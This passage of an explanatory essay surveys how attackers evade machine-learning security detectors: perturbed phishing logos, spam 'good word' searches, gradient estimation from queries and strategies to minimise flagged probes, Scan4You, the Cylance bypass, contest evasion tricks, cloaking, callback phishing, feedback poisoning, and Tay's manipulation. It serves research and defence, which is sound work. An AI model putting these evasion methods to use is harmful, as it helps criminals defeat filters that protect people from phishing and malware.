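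Under other assumptions, the bias runs the other way. An attack that makes only the smallest change needed to flip the verdict leaves the page's score close to the threshold, where scores are likely to be uncertain. Attackers who can't see the score also have to prepare their pages on a surrogate model, and an attack that transfers only partly may lower the real score without lowering it enough. If many phishers were running mediocre optimized attacks, some of their pages should have reached the analysts. The study is therefore stronger evidence against widespread, clumsy optimization than against optimization by a few skilled attackers.

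Reviewers inspecting pages by eye could have missed even clumsy optimized attacks. A person can see that a logo is blurred but not that each pixel is slightly too bright or too dark. A page changed this way would look like an ordinary copy of a login page, and none of the eleven tactics would describe it. The reviewers may have passed over such pages while searching for candidates. If they could have identified every optimized page, finding none in a random sample of 100 would put the true share among similar pages below about 3%, with 95% confidence, but visual inspection isn't reliable enough to justify a limit that precise.

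The same selection affects the simple tricks. The sample excludes pages whose tricks worked perfectly and pages that the detector confidently blocked despite their tricks. Company name style was the most common tactic in the sample, but it may not be the one phishers use most or the one that works best. Pages with no logo could be far more common among those that the detector allowed.

Apruzzese and colleagues base their conclusion partly on the argument that an attacker who can succeed by blurring a logo has little reason to do anything more elaborate. The argument is reasonable, but the pages in the sample are awkward evidence for it because they only partly succeeded. The tricks kept the detector from blocking the pages automatically, but human analysts then reviewed them. Partial success may still be enough for the attacker if the page collects passwords before an analyst reviews it.

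### Known phishing pages that detectors missed

Researchers need a separate source of known phishing pages to study the ones a detector missed. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, used reports to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which collects phishing addresses from security companies, banks and internet providers. They started with 15.7 million addresses from July 2021 to July 2023 and could load 6.1 million of the pages. After removing error pages, grouping similar screenshots and limiting the size of each group, they had 451,514 pages that imitated 270 brands.

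They ran six detectors from the research literature on the whole set. Phishpedia, one of the better ones, finds the logo in a screenshot, converts it into a list of numbers and compares it with stored logos of known brands. It flags the page if the similarity reaches 0.83 and the page's domain doesn't belong to the matching brand. A phishing page can therefore escape detection if it has no logo, if the software looks for the logo in the wrong place, or if the logo doesn't resemble any stored version closely enough.

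Many pages escaped detection because Phishpedia's list of logos was incomplete. With its original list of 3,064 logo images, Phishpedia caught 74.5% of the pages that imitated brands it covered. After researchers added about a hundred images of logo variants from 2016 to 2023, the rate rose to 88.0% and more than half of the misses disappeared. The phishers behind the newly caught pages had probably just copied a version of the logo that wasn't on the original list.

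The team also examined 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each detector. Of Phishpedia's 1,000 misses, 736 had a visible peculiarity, most often an outdated logo (194), an altered logo background (157) or a missing logo (88). PhishIntention, a related detector that also checks whether the page asks for credentials, had 555 misses with visible peculiarities. For the two detectors that compare whole screenshots, the team found it hard to tell what had caused a particular miss.

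This result largely agrees with the earlier phishing study, and it covers pages that the detectors had classified as harmless. But the phishers did not face these detectors, which the researchers had retrained for the study. A page that evades Phishpedia may not have evaded whatever product protected the intended victims. The collection also contains only pages that someone had recognized and reported as phishing, so it may be missing the most successful ones.

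The remaining 264 of Phishpedia's misses had logos that looked similar to the real ones. Phishpedia missed some of these for other reasons, such as a wrongly located logo, which left 206 for closer analysis. Of these, 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues think such findings "could indicate potential adversarial manipulation", in which attackers keep a logo convincing to people but push its score below the threshold.

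The scores don't support this very well. Phishpedia missed all of these pages, so they must have scored below 0.83, and a range from 0.6 to 0.83 is wide. We would need to know how ordinary imperfect copies score to tell whether attackers were aiming just below the threshold. Attackers also couldn't have tuned their logos to the retrained model's exact scores, though a logo prepared on a similar model might still evade it.

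The team also compared each suspicious logo with a genuine one, using the same structural similarity index as the moderation study. All 206 of Phishpedia's cases scored below 0.7, so these logos differed considerably from the genuine ones chosen for comparison. This is evidence against small computed changes. A poor choice of genuine logo would lower the score, but a matching logo with a nearly invisible perturbation should usually score much higher.

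The example most suggestive of an optimized attack is a fake Facebook logo that looked authentic. The team analysed it with LIME, which estimates which parts of an image contributed to a model's output, and found differences in areas that could matter to the model but that people might overlook. This is consistent with an optimized attack, but also with a slightly inaccurate copy, because any difference that lowers the score will affect something the model uses.

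### Visible and computed changes to the same logos

Ji and colleagues also made their own manipulated pages, which allows a more direct comparison. They took login or main pages of 110 brands, altered the logos and gave the pages misspelled domains such as faceb00k.com. Some alterations were visible and based on the real phishing pages. The others were perturbations computed with five attack methods, including the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and its repeated version.

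| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Different colours | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Different font | 34.7% | 13.2% |
| Upper or lower case swapped | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| Resized | 60.6% | 21.2% |
| Computed perturbation | 58.7% | 21.0% |

*Share of pages with misspelled domains that each detector caught, from Ji and colleagues.*

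The computed perturbations lowered Phishpedia's detection rate by about 9 percentage points, while blurring lowered it by 35 and changing the colours lowered it by 50. PhishIntention already had a low detection rate because it also requires signs of a credential form, but it showed much the same pattern. Resizing the logo, though also a visible change, had little effect.

The team prepared the perturbations on one model and transferred them to others, so an attacker with the target's parameters could presumably mount a stronger optimized attack. The perturbations were also meant to be hard to see, whereas a victim might notice that a phisher has recoloured the Facebook logo. The team did not run a user study to measure how many people would notice.

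Still, a transferred attack is often the realistic alternative for a phisher, and against these detectors it was less effective than changing the font. A phisher who knew both results would have good reason to stay with simple tricks unless victims were noticing them. This evidence supports the economic argument better than the 100 uncertain pages do, although it comes from research detectors, not a commercial product.

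### What forensics could add

Apruzzese and colleagues hope that digital forensics will eventually determine where such pages come from. They cite two papers from 2022, one on tracing poisoned training data and one on protecting models that have leaked. A phishing page from an unknown author is a different problem, because the investigator doesn't have the attacker's model or, usually, the original image.

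If the genuine logo is available, an investigator can subtract it from the phisher's version and look at the difference. A blur mostly changes pixels along the edges of shapes, while recolouring changes whole areas uniformly. The one-step gradient attack changes pixels in uniform steps, which would show quite clearly in an untouched image file. More elaborate attacks leave less regular patterns, and resizing or compressing the image can destroy them.

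A second test measures what the change does to a detector's score. Let $g(x)$ be the phishing score of a page with the genuine logo and $\delta$ the phisher's change. An investigator could compute

$$R = \frac{g(x) - g(x+\delta)}{D}$$

where $D$ is the typical size of the shift in the score from random changes as large as $\delta$. An ordinary random change would give an $R$ of around 1 or less in size. For a linear score, the earlier calculation suggests that an optimized change could reach about $\sqrt{n}$ for an image of $n$ pixels. As an illustration, that would be 100 for a logo of 100 by 100 pixels. Real detectors aren't linear, but a very large $R$ would be hard to explain as random noise.

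A large $R$ could still come from a blur or a crop, because these remove the features the detector relies on. The investigator would therefore also need to compare the page with ordinary blurs and crops of the same size. The test works best on the model that the attacker used. If the attacker prepared the page on an unknown surrogate and the change barely transfers to the investigator's model, $R$ may be small even though an algorithm chose every pixel.

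When a program selects a blur, a single image may contain no trace of the search, but a series of pages might. If the same phishing page appeared with many slightly different strengths of blur, and the later versions consistently scored lower, that would suggest someone was measuring the results. However, the attacker might have been adjusting the page by hand, and a search on a private surrogate model would leave no such series.

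The attacker's tools would be stronger evidence. If police or a security company obtained the software that built a page, they could check whether it contained a surrogate model and a search procedure. Examining the software comes closest to asking the attacker, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe as the only way to be completely certain. Even then, other phishers could have copied the computed change by hand, like the "/Linearized" keyword.

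Some of these tests can use material that is already public. Apruzzese and colleagues have released screenshots of their 100 pages, and Ji and colleagues have shared the 6,000 missed pages they reviewed, including the HTML. Original logo files would be better evidence than screenshots, because a browser may resize a logo before displaying it and blur away a small perturbation.

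## Trial and error against a live detector

A phisher has to learn the detector's verdict to know whether a change, such as blurring the logo, helped. He can then keep the changes that work and drop the rest. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how much this feedback helps a spammer who pads his message with harmless words.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, like POPFile, and the other used maximum entropy, now better known as logistic regression. Logistic regression also gives each word a weight, but it chooses the weights that best separate spam from wanted mail. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

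| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes things worse | Makes things worse | 0 |
| Most common in general English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 | 0 |
| Much more common in ordinary text than in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 | 0 |
| First good words that a search finds | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best good words that a search finds | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

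*Words needed to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, from Lowd and Meek. The ranges cover four collections of English text.*

Random words backfired because so many spammers were already using them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites the experiment as showing that random and common words don't work against naive Bayes. But the third method, which also needed no feedback, worked quite well. The spammer ranks words by how much more often they occur in, say, Reuters news articles than in a public archive of spam. This is close to how naive Bayes sets its weights, so the spammer is building a rough surrogate of the filter.

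The usual summary, that a spammer without feedback needs 112 or 149 words, slightly understates the difficulty. The Reuters articles gave the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, and a collection of old Usenet posts did the reverse. A spammer without feedback wouldn't know which list to use, and with the wrong one he would need 257 or 735 words.

### Searching at the threshold

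In the simpler of the two searches, the spammer starts with a legitimate message that the filter passes and a spam message that it blocks. He changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word, one barely legitimate and the other barely spam. He then tests each dictionary word by adding it to the barely-spam version. If the message passes, the word is a good one.

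The longer search also ranks the good words. The spammer first finds bad words, which push the barely legitimate message over the threshold, then adds a bad word and a good word to that message together. If it still passes, the good word is the stronger of the two. With enough of these comparisons, the spammer can identify the strongest good words.

Feedback reduced the number of words needed by a factor of about 4 for naive Bayes and about 17 for maximum entropy. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31% less spam at the same false alarm rate, but it put a lot of weight on a few words. Its best single word provided 63% of what the median blocked spam needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. An attacker can find such a word by searching through the dictionary but will rarely guess it.

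A shorter word list may not be worth the extra queries. Against naive Bayes, the longer search saved 30 words but took almost 59,000 more queries, and a spammer can hide 30 more words in an email with almost no effort. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million messages through, but said even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

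The lists also stop working once the filter's owner retrains it. Before retraining, adding up to 100 words from a searched list cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and nearly 100%, depending on the filter and the search. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on messages padded from the same lists, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, so a spammer would have to search again. Lowd and Meek called this experiment preliminary, and it doesn't show whether spammers or filter owners would win if they kept searching and retraining.

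### Estimating a gradient from answers

Testing one word at a time is slow when an input has many features. An attacker who can see the detector's score $g$ can instead change all the features at once, at random, and check whether the score went up or down. After $m$ such tests he computes

$$\hat{\nabla} g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{g(x+\sigma u_i)-g(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i$$

where each $u_i$ is a random direction and $\sigma$ is a small step size. A direction that raised the score counts positively in the average and one that lowered it counts negatively. The parts of the random directions that have nothing to do with the score tend to cancel, and what remains points roughly along the gradient. The attacker moves the input the opposite way and starts again.

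For a linear score with $d$ features, the cosine of the angle between the true gradient and an estimate from $m$ tests is roughly $1/\sqrt{1+d/m}$. With 100 tests on a digit image of 784 pixels, the cosine is about 0.34. A step along the estimate lowers the score about a third as fast as a step along the true gradient, but about nine times as fast as a typical random step. An attacker can therefore make progress with far fewer queries than pixels.

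Some detectors reveal only a verdict, but the attacker can still estimate the gradient. The attacker first moves the input to the threshold, as Lowd and Meek did with emails, then tries random steps from there, counting those that get blocked as positive and those that pass as negative. In the linear case, this takes about 1.6 times as many tests for the same accuracy, plus the queries needed to reach the threshold.

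The method suits images better than emails or programs, because text can't be changed by a fraction of a word. For emails and programs, an automated search usually has to choose among whole edits and keep the ones that help evade the detector.

### When a query sets off the alarm

These calculations count all queries equally, but a query that the detector flags often harms the attacker more than one it misses. The mail provider may close the account that sent it or block the address it came from, and the blocked message can become training data. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook stops rapid, repeated automated queries before they reach its content classifiers.

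The first stage of Lowd and Meek's search starts from a message that passes and stops at the first one the filter blocks, so it uses exactly one flagged query, but it may need many queries in total. Suppose 1,000 single-word changes lead from the legitimate message to the spam, and the verdict flips at one of them. An attacker who tests the midpoint and keeps halving the range finds that change in 10 queries, but the filter may flag all of them.

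A compromise is to test the message after 45 changes, then after 44 more, then after 43 more, until the filter flags a version. The attacker then goes back to the last version that passed and makes one change at a time, testing after each. This takes at most 45 queries, and at most two of them are flagged. The same method solves the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall when only two eggs can be broken.

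| Search | Queries | Flagged | Extra cost of 1 | Extra cost of 100 | Extra cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the range | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1,010 | 10,010 |
| Shrinking strides | 45 | 2 | 47 | 245 | 2,045 |
| One change at a time | 999 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,099 | 1,999 |

*Illustrative worst-case cost of finding the flip. Each query costs 1 unit, and each flagged query costs the extra amount in the column heading.*

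The search with the fewest queries is best for an attacker only when a flagged query does little more harm to the attack than an unflagged one. Research that ranks attacks by total queries can therefore favour methods that set off the detector too often for a real attacker to use. Estimating a gradient at the detector's threshold is one such method, because about half of the random steps from there are flagged.

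The second stage of Lowd and Meek's search is even riskier for the spammer. It tests each word by adding it to a message that the filter already blocks, and the message passes only if the word is good. In more than 60% of their trials, the simpler search found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries. If a run tests 1,000 words to find 100 good ones, the filter flags 900 messages. Against a provider that closes accounts quickly, the spammer might do better with the Reuters list.

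Testing on a private copy of the detector avoids most of this cost, as a surrogate model does.

### Scan4You

Malware authors had much the same problem when testing their files, because legitimate scanning services share data about uploaded files with antivirus companies. A test could therefore give defenders a sample before the attack began. Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs ran Scan4You, a service that charged a fee to check a file or web address against many antivirus products and tell the user whether they detected it. Scan4You did not report results to antivirus companies, and in *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit described this anonymity as the service's key feature.

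The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service* reports that Scan4You ran from at least 2009 to 2016 and had thousands of users or more. One customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from US stores, which cost one retailer about $292 million. Another customer developed Citadel, a malware toolkit used to infect more than 11 million computers. He connected Scan4You directly to the toolkit so that Citadel users could scan their files without visiting the website.

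The jury convicted Bondars of two conspiracy counts and of aiding computer intrusions, but acquitted him of aiding wire fraud. The trial judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison and found a loss of $20.5 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. The appeals court upheld the convictions.

The case is much better evidence about real attackers than a contest or a laboratory experiment. Criminals paid for feedback from detectors and wanted it without alerting the defenders. Saying that "attackers guess" is therefore an incomplete description of malware authors, since many also checked their guesses.

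It is less clear whether users optimized their files. The court opinion and the press releases describe how users scanned files but not how they chose what to change next. Because many products scanned each file, a user could treat the number of detections as a crude score. A program that repacked a file until that number reached zero would be running an automated search. The Citadel connection would have made such a program easy to build, but automatic scanning is also useful to someone who makes every change by hand. Antivirus products of the period also relied heavily on stored signatures, so a file that passed had not necessarily fooled a learned model.

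Even Scan4You's queries were less private than its users believed. Trend Micro, which helped the FBI investigate the service, describes the leak in *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*. The operators had switched off the reports that Trend Micro's software normally sends about scanned files, but their checks of web addresses still went to Trend Micro's servers. Malware authors usually checked their addresses just before a campaign, so in many cases Trend Micro could block new malicious domains before the criminals used them.

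Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after the arrests of Bondars and Martisevs. Trend Micro expected many users to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major rival still online, but saw no significant growth there and concluded that most had stopped using public services of this kind. However, the figures cover only checks of web addresses, so they would not show a move by people who scanned only files. Some users may also have begun testing on private copies of antivirus products.

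### The Cylance bypass

Anyone who can get hold of a security product can reverse-engineer it. This is how the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber found the game strings, mentioned earlier, that got malware past Cylance's antivirus product. The product classified programs with a neural network, and the researchers learned that it relied heavily on the strings in a file and was strongly biased towards one video game. SC Media reported that the bias arose because Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

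Skylight's summary in the AI Incident Database reports that the bypass worked on all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) puts the reported success rate at about 85% and adds that the bypass worked only 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests. The difference matters little to an attacker who can check a file before using it. CERT judged the effort low at either rate, because an unsophisticated attacker could add the strings without rewriting the malware.

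Skylight published the bypass on 18 July 2019 without first informing Cylance, as Loeb (2019) noted in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Cylance disputed that the bypass was "universal" and released an automatic patch three days later. The patch added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Cylance considered the flaw fully fixed. CERT expected the patch to stop these particular strings but thought the remaining features almost certainly still made similar attacks possible.

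The bypass is closest to trial and error by hand, with unusually good knowledge of the target, though it doesn't fit neatly on the scale of six methods from blind change to gradients. The researchers had the product itself, the access a gradient attack requires, but they used it to understand the model and then chose the strings by reasoning. For anyone who copied the strings afterwards, the bypass was trade knowledge. CERT still advised developers to test their products with software that generates adversarial examples automatically. Such a tool might have found the same weakness if it could add strings.

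### The 2021 evasion contest

The MLSEC 2021 contest offers a closer look at how much human work queries take. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to edit the HTML so that seven detectors each gave a phishing probability below 0.1, while the page still looked the same in a browser. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the organizer's account, explains that the detectors were versions of one model. Later versions limited the values of more and more features, so that contestants could not win by pushing a feature to an extreme. Contestants earned a point each time a page evaded a detector, and the number of queries decided ties.

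Submitting all ten pages once took 70 queries, so 320 queries covered fewer than five full rounds. The organizers' own test had taken about 5,000 queries, even though the testers knew something about the system.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | Two Kaspersky researchers, by hand |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | Unpublished |
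| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | Ryan Reeves, working alone |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | Probably automated |

*The four perfect scores, from Apruzzese and colleagues and CUJO AI.*

The published solutions resemble the spammers' tricks, which gave the filter different content from what the recipient saw. The Kaspersky pair encoded each phishing page as a string of letters and digits, mixed in Bible verses to make the mix of characters look more natural, and added a script that rebuilt the page in the browser. Reeves also encoded the page, drawing on trade knowledge, but hid it inside the HTML of a harmless one. He chose the harmless page through a simple query search, working down a list of popular websites until he found one that passed all seven detectors, Adobe's home page.

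Apruzzese and colleagues use the contest to argue that query counts don't measure human effort. The winning pair used about half as many queries as Reeves but finished 30 days later. The paper calls this an eightfold increase in time, although two people for 42 days is seven times as much as one person for 12 days.

Neither figure measures how much work the winners did. They followed what they called a "wait-and-see" approach, watching the public leaderboard before committing themselves, so they may have spent much of the 42 days waiting. They later wrote that when they started work, the leader already had a perfect score with 343 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account, and it can't be quite right, because the second-placed team reached that score on day 41, ten days after the winners made their first submission on day 31.

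According to the logs, the winners submitted nine pages that evaded every detector only seven hours after the 343-query solution was complete. We don't know what they had prepared beforehand, so we can't tell whether the work took them a few hours or several weeks. The comparison with Reeves is therefore too uncertain to estimate how much human effort it takes to save a query.

The weaker claim has better support. The winners considered copying the model, which would have taken many queries, but dropped the idea because of the tie-break. The fourth-placed team presumably automated most of its work, and it also scored 70 points. A phisher who could query freely might well prefer to do the same. But sending more queries did not guarantee success. The last-placed contestant sent 110,222, or about 2,600 a day, and scored 3 points.

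The same series held a malware contest a year earlier. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning detector combined ordinary malware detection with a layer designed to counter attackers who probed it with queries, and it stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their files past every detector, including this one, by embedding the malware in another program. They had found that this simple change removed most of the models' ability to detect it.

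Organizers can also retrain the detectors on last year's entries. Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024), in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*, describe trying the 2021 encoding trick in the 2022 phishing contest, where it earned only 20 of 80 possible points. They then stopped using a script and laid the phishing page over a harmless one, with a blank sheet between them to hide the harmless page from the visitor. They tested the first phishing page with ten different websites underneath, and only Pinterest got it past all eight detectors. The final version scored 46 points and took third place, though four of the ten pages earned nothing because they no longer looked the same as the originals.

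## Getting past the system without fooling the model

The phishing contests gave contestants direct access to the detectors and showed them the scores. In a real service, the model is part of a larger system, in which other software selects the inputs that reach the model, converts them into the right form and acts on its output. Many network intrusion detection systems, for example, separately handle traffic that matches a known signature, so that traffic never reaches the model.

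An attacker can succeed even when the model makes no mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a research attack on the step that resizes images before a model classifies them. Resizing turns the attacker's image into a picture of something else, which the model then labels correctly. Other researchers made self-driving cars stop for flat "phantom" figures. The cars behaved as intended, because their designers had given priority to anything shaped like a person.

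To judge how much a better model would help against such attacks, we can imagine a perfect one that correctly classifies every input it receives, provided the input contains enough information to do so. Such a model has no adversarial examples, so an attack that would still work against it exploits something else in the system.

### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues use Facebook's spam defences to show how complicated such a system can be. In their example, a spammer wants to post a pornographic image with a link that users might click. Most research on this kind of attack assumes a single classifier that examines the content and returns a verdict the attacker can see. Facebook has four layers of checks, and the spammer has to get past all of them.

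| Layer | What it checks | Typical targets |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is performing the action | Scripts, bots, browser extensions |
| Access | Whether the user obtained permission to post legitimately | Fake or stolen accounts, stolen access tokens |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's | Spam, fake engagement, bulk copying of data |
| Application | Whether the content itself breaks a rule | Nudity, hate speech, terrorism |

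*Facebook's layers, from Apruzzese and colleagues.*

The automation layer covers the most traffic, including traffic from visitors who only read pages and haven't logged in. Posting requires an account, so the access layer can look for signs that the account is fake or stolen. Spammers have to behave differently from ordinary users, so the activity layer checks whom an account interacts with, what mix of actions it takes and how fast it acts.

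Only the application layer checks for particular kinds of banned content, and Facebook regards it as the last line of defence. The other layers work much the same way whatever the spammer posts, and some of their checks need no machine learning. Content classifiers handle what those layers can't catch, such as nudity or a gun listing that an ordinary user posts from his own account. If the other layers work well, most of the violations left for the classifiers are small and come from real people.

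A perfect nudity detector would catch the spammer's image, but he could still use the same fake accounts to copy user data. If Facebook has already recognized an account as fake, a computed change that fools the detector won't help him.

Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them. The layers also pass information to each other. If an account looks suspicious but not enough to block, Facebook may allow it fewer actions. A separate component then decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop programs) or wait. The same post can get different responses for reasons outside the spammer's control.

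This makes it hard to search for a better input by trial and error. Suppose Facebook blocks a spammer's image, so he adds some noise and posts it again, and Facebook blocks that too. He may have added too little noise, or the noise may have fooled the classifier and Facebook blocked the post because the first one had made his account suspicious. A program that estimated a gradient from these responses would partly be measuring the account's reputation.

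Apruzzese and colleagues give no figures for how many attackers each layer stops. Their description explains why an optimized attack on the classifier could fail on Facebook, but not how often it would fail.

### Cloaking

Phishers can keep a phishing page from reaching the classifier. When someone opens a web page, the browser sends the server its network address, a description of the browser and device, and often the address of the previous page. A cloaked phishing site uses this information to sort visitors into likely victims and likely crawlers, which are programs that security companies use to inspect pages. Likely victims get the fake login form. Likely crawlers get an error message or a harmless page, which a classifier can correctly label as harmless.

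Many phishers set up their sites with phishing kits, ready-made packages that often include these filters. In *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk on phishing research, Doupé describes 2,300 configuration files from such kits. The files contained 1.5 million instructions, about 340,000 of them distinct, and phishers used them heavily to block security organizations.

Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019) measured how much cloaking helps in *PhishFarm*. With PayPal's permission, they put up imitations of its login page that could not transmit passwords. In the main test, in mid-2018, they reported 396 sites to each of five organizations and monitored for 72 hours whether browsers blocked them. Each group had 66 sites without cloaking and 66 with each of five filters, which the team modelled on real cloaking methods.

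Cloaking roughly halved the chance of a block. Of the sites that crawlers tried to visit, browsers blocked 23.0% of those with cloaking and 49.4% of those without. Browsers also took longer to block cloaked sites, an average of 238 minutes compared with 126 for sites without cloaking. The results varied a lot by filter and by who received the report.

| Who could see the phishing page | Reported to Google | Reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group |
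|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 97.0% | 57.6% |
| Phone users only | 0% | 0% |
| Desktop users in the US | 3.1% | 34.4% |
| Desktop users outside the US | 95.3% | 0% |
| Everyone except known security organizations and bots | 10.6% | 80.3% |
| Browsers that ran a script on the page | 71.2% | 0% |

*Share of reported sites that at least one browser blocked, from Oest and colleagues.*

Google did badly on the US-only sites because its crawler almost always made its first visit from an address outside the US and did not try again if that visit failed. A second visit from a US address might have exposed the site, but a perfect model would have made almost no difference. The Anti-Phishing Working Group had different weaknesses, so a phisher who chose a filter to evade one organization could still get caught by another.

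According to their records, crawlers tried to visit 1,333 cloaked sites and retrieved the phishing page at least once from 818 of them, or 61%. By a rough estimate, a perfect model would have raised the share of blocked sites from 23% to 61% if it had led to a block for every phishing page retrieved. It would still have missed the other 39%, because the crawlers never retrieved their phishing pages.

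Even 61% is probably too optimistic, because some of the failures after retrieval had little to do with classification. Google and Microsoft did not appear to share their findings effectively, so a site one recognized could stay open in the other's browsers. In the 2018 test, Chrome, Safari and Firefox showed no warnings on phones, even for sites their desktop versions blocked, because a new data-saving method of sending the blocklist to phones didn't work as intended. Google and Mozilla fixed this in September 2018 after the team contacted them, and Google also began to list phone-only sites.

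Cloaking can also make a site easier to detect. Microsoft's blocklist caught 21.2% of the uncloaked sites reported to it but 45.5% of the cloaked sites that required a script. Oest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may have treated cloaking as a sign of phishing.

The absolute rates may not apply to real phishing, because the team used random domain names and reported each site only once, while a real campaign often gives defenders more clues and more reports. But phishers do use cloaking. According to Doupé's slides, 23.3% of phishing websites cloaked themselves with scripts in 2018, and 33.7% did in 2019. The slides also cover a later test of 150 sites that used a form of cloaking based on user interaction, in which Chrome and Opera blocked none of the sites and Edge blocked 21. *PhishTime*, a follow-up to PhishFarm, attributes most of the real-world impact of large-scale phishing to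 attacks that try to evade blocklists.

### Phishing by telephone

In callback phishing, the victim receives the same message that the filter examined, but the message contains a phone number instead of a link or attachment. The attack continues in a phone conversation, which the email filter can't monitor.

Microsoft described one such series of campaigns, BazaCall (also spelled BazarCall), in July 2021. A typical email warned that a free trial of a photo editing service or recipe website was about to end, and that the company would charge the recipient's credit card. People who called the number in the email to cancel reached a person in a fraudulent call centre, who told them to download an Excel file from a website and enable its macros, which are small programs inside the file. The macros installed malware called BazaLoader.

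Some callers deliberately clicked past a warning from Microsoft's security filter to get the file. Microsoft thinks the agents probably told them to and threatened them with the credit card charge. Once the malware was running, attackers took control of the computer by hand and explored the network. In some cases they stole data, and in others they installed ransomware, which they could do within 48 hours of the first infection.

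In a later post, Microsoft described the phone number as a way to evade email detection. An email the attackers rewrote for this purpose arguably counts as an adversarial example under the broad definition. But it differs from a blocked message by more than a small change, so resistance to small perturbations would do little to help a filter catch it.

A perfect filter might not have been enough either. Real companies also send renewal notices with phone numbers, and the attackers used business names that resembled real ones. It may be impossible to tell from the message alone whether the number belongs to the company. A filter could check for other clues, such as a subscription notice sent from a free email account, but a small business might send its notices that way too.

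The campaigns left a pattern because the attackers tracked each recipient with an identification number, usually one to three letters followed by nine to fifteen digits. Microsoft published a simple search for subject lines that contained such a number and a word like "trial" or "premium". The search needed no machine learning, but it was easy to evade. In one recent campaign, the number appeared only in the body of the email.

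As a more general defence, Microsoft used what its security software detected on infected computers, either BazaLoader or the attackers' later behaviour, to block the related emails. This protects later recipients but depends on detecting the attack on someone else's computer first.

### False feedback

An attacker who can't easily change a message may be able to change what the filter learns from it. Gmail lets users mark a message in the spam folder as not spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview of attacks Google had faced, says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of their own spam as not spam. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

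The word-counting filter described earlier, in which "mortgage" had an illustrative weight of 3.9, shows how this could work. Suppose the word occurs in 1,000 of 10,000 spam messages and 20 of 10,000 wanted ones. A spammer then sends 480 messages containing the word to accounts he controls and reports them as wanted. The word now occurs in 500 of 10,480 messages labelled as wanted, and its weight falls to

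$$\ln\frac{1{,}000/10{,}000}{500/10{,}480} \approx 0.7$$

for everyone who uses the filter. The spammer no longer has to disguise the word, and he supplied only 2.3% of the training messages.

Gmail is much harder to mislead than this because it combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations. Bursztein does not say whether any of the four attempts succeeded. In a research experiment, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made another statistical filter, SpamBayes, useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. They also showed that an attacker could keep a victim from receiving particular emails.

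Even a perfect model would start making mistakes if its owner kept retraining it on false reports. Training it to resist small perturbations wouldn't help, because that teaches the model to keep giving an input its training label when someone slightly changes the input, and here the training label is wrong.

Bursztein's remedies therefore concern the data and the release process. A provider can limit how many examples each user contributes, which would force the spammer to use many more accounts. It can run a new classifier alongside the old one and investigate when their classifications differ too much. It can also withhold a classifier that fails on a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages.

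False feedback can also hurt other people's content. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. A model can read each of those ratings correctly and still produce a misleading average. Bursztein advises checking whether feedback is authentic before letting it trigger penalties. The criminals who fed deepfakes to the Chinese tax office's face check also relied on a system that accepted false input.

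### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the style of a 19-year-old woman. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, Tay used people's replies to refine its conversational model. Within a day it was posting offensive messages. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

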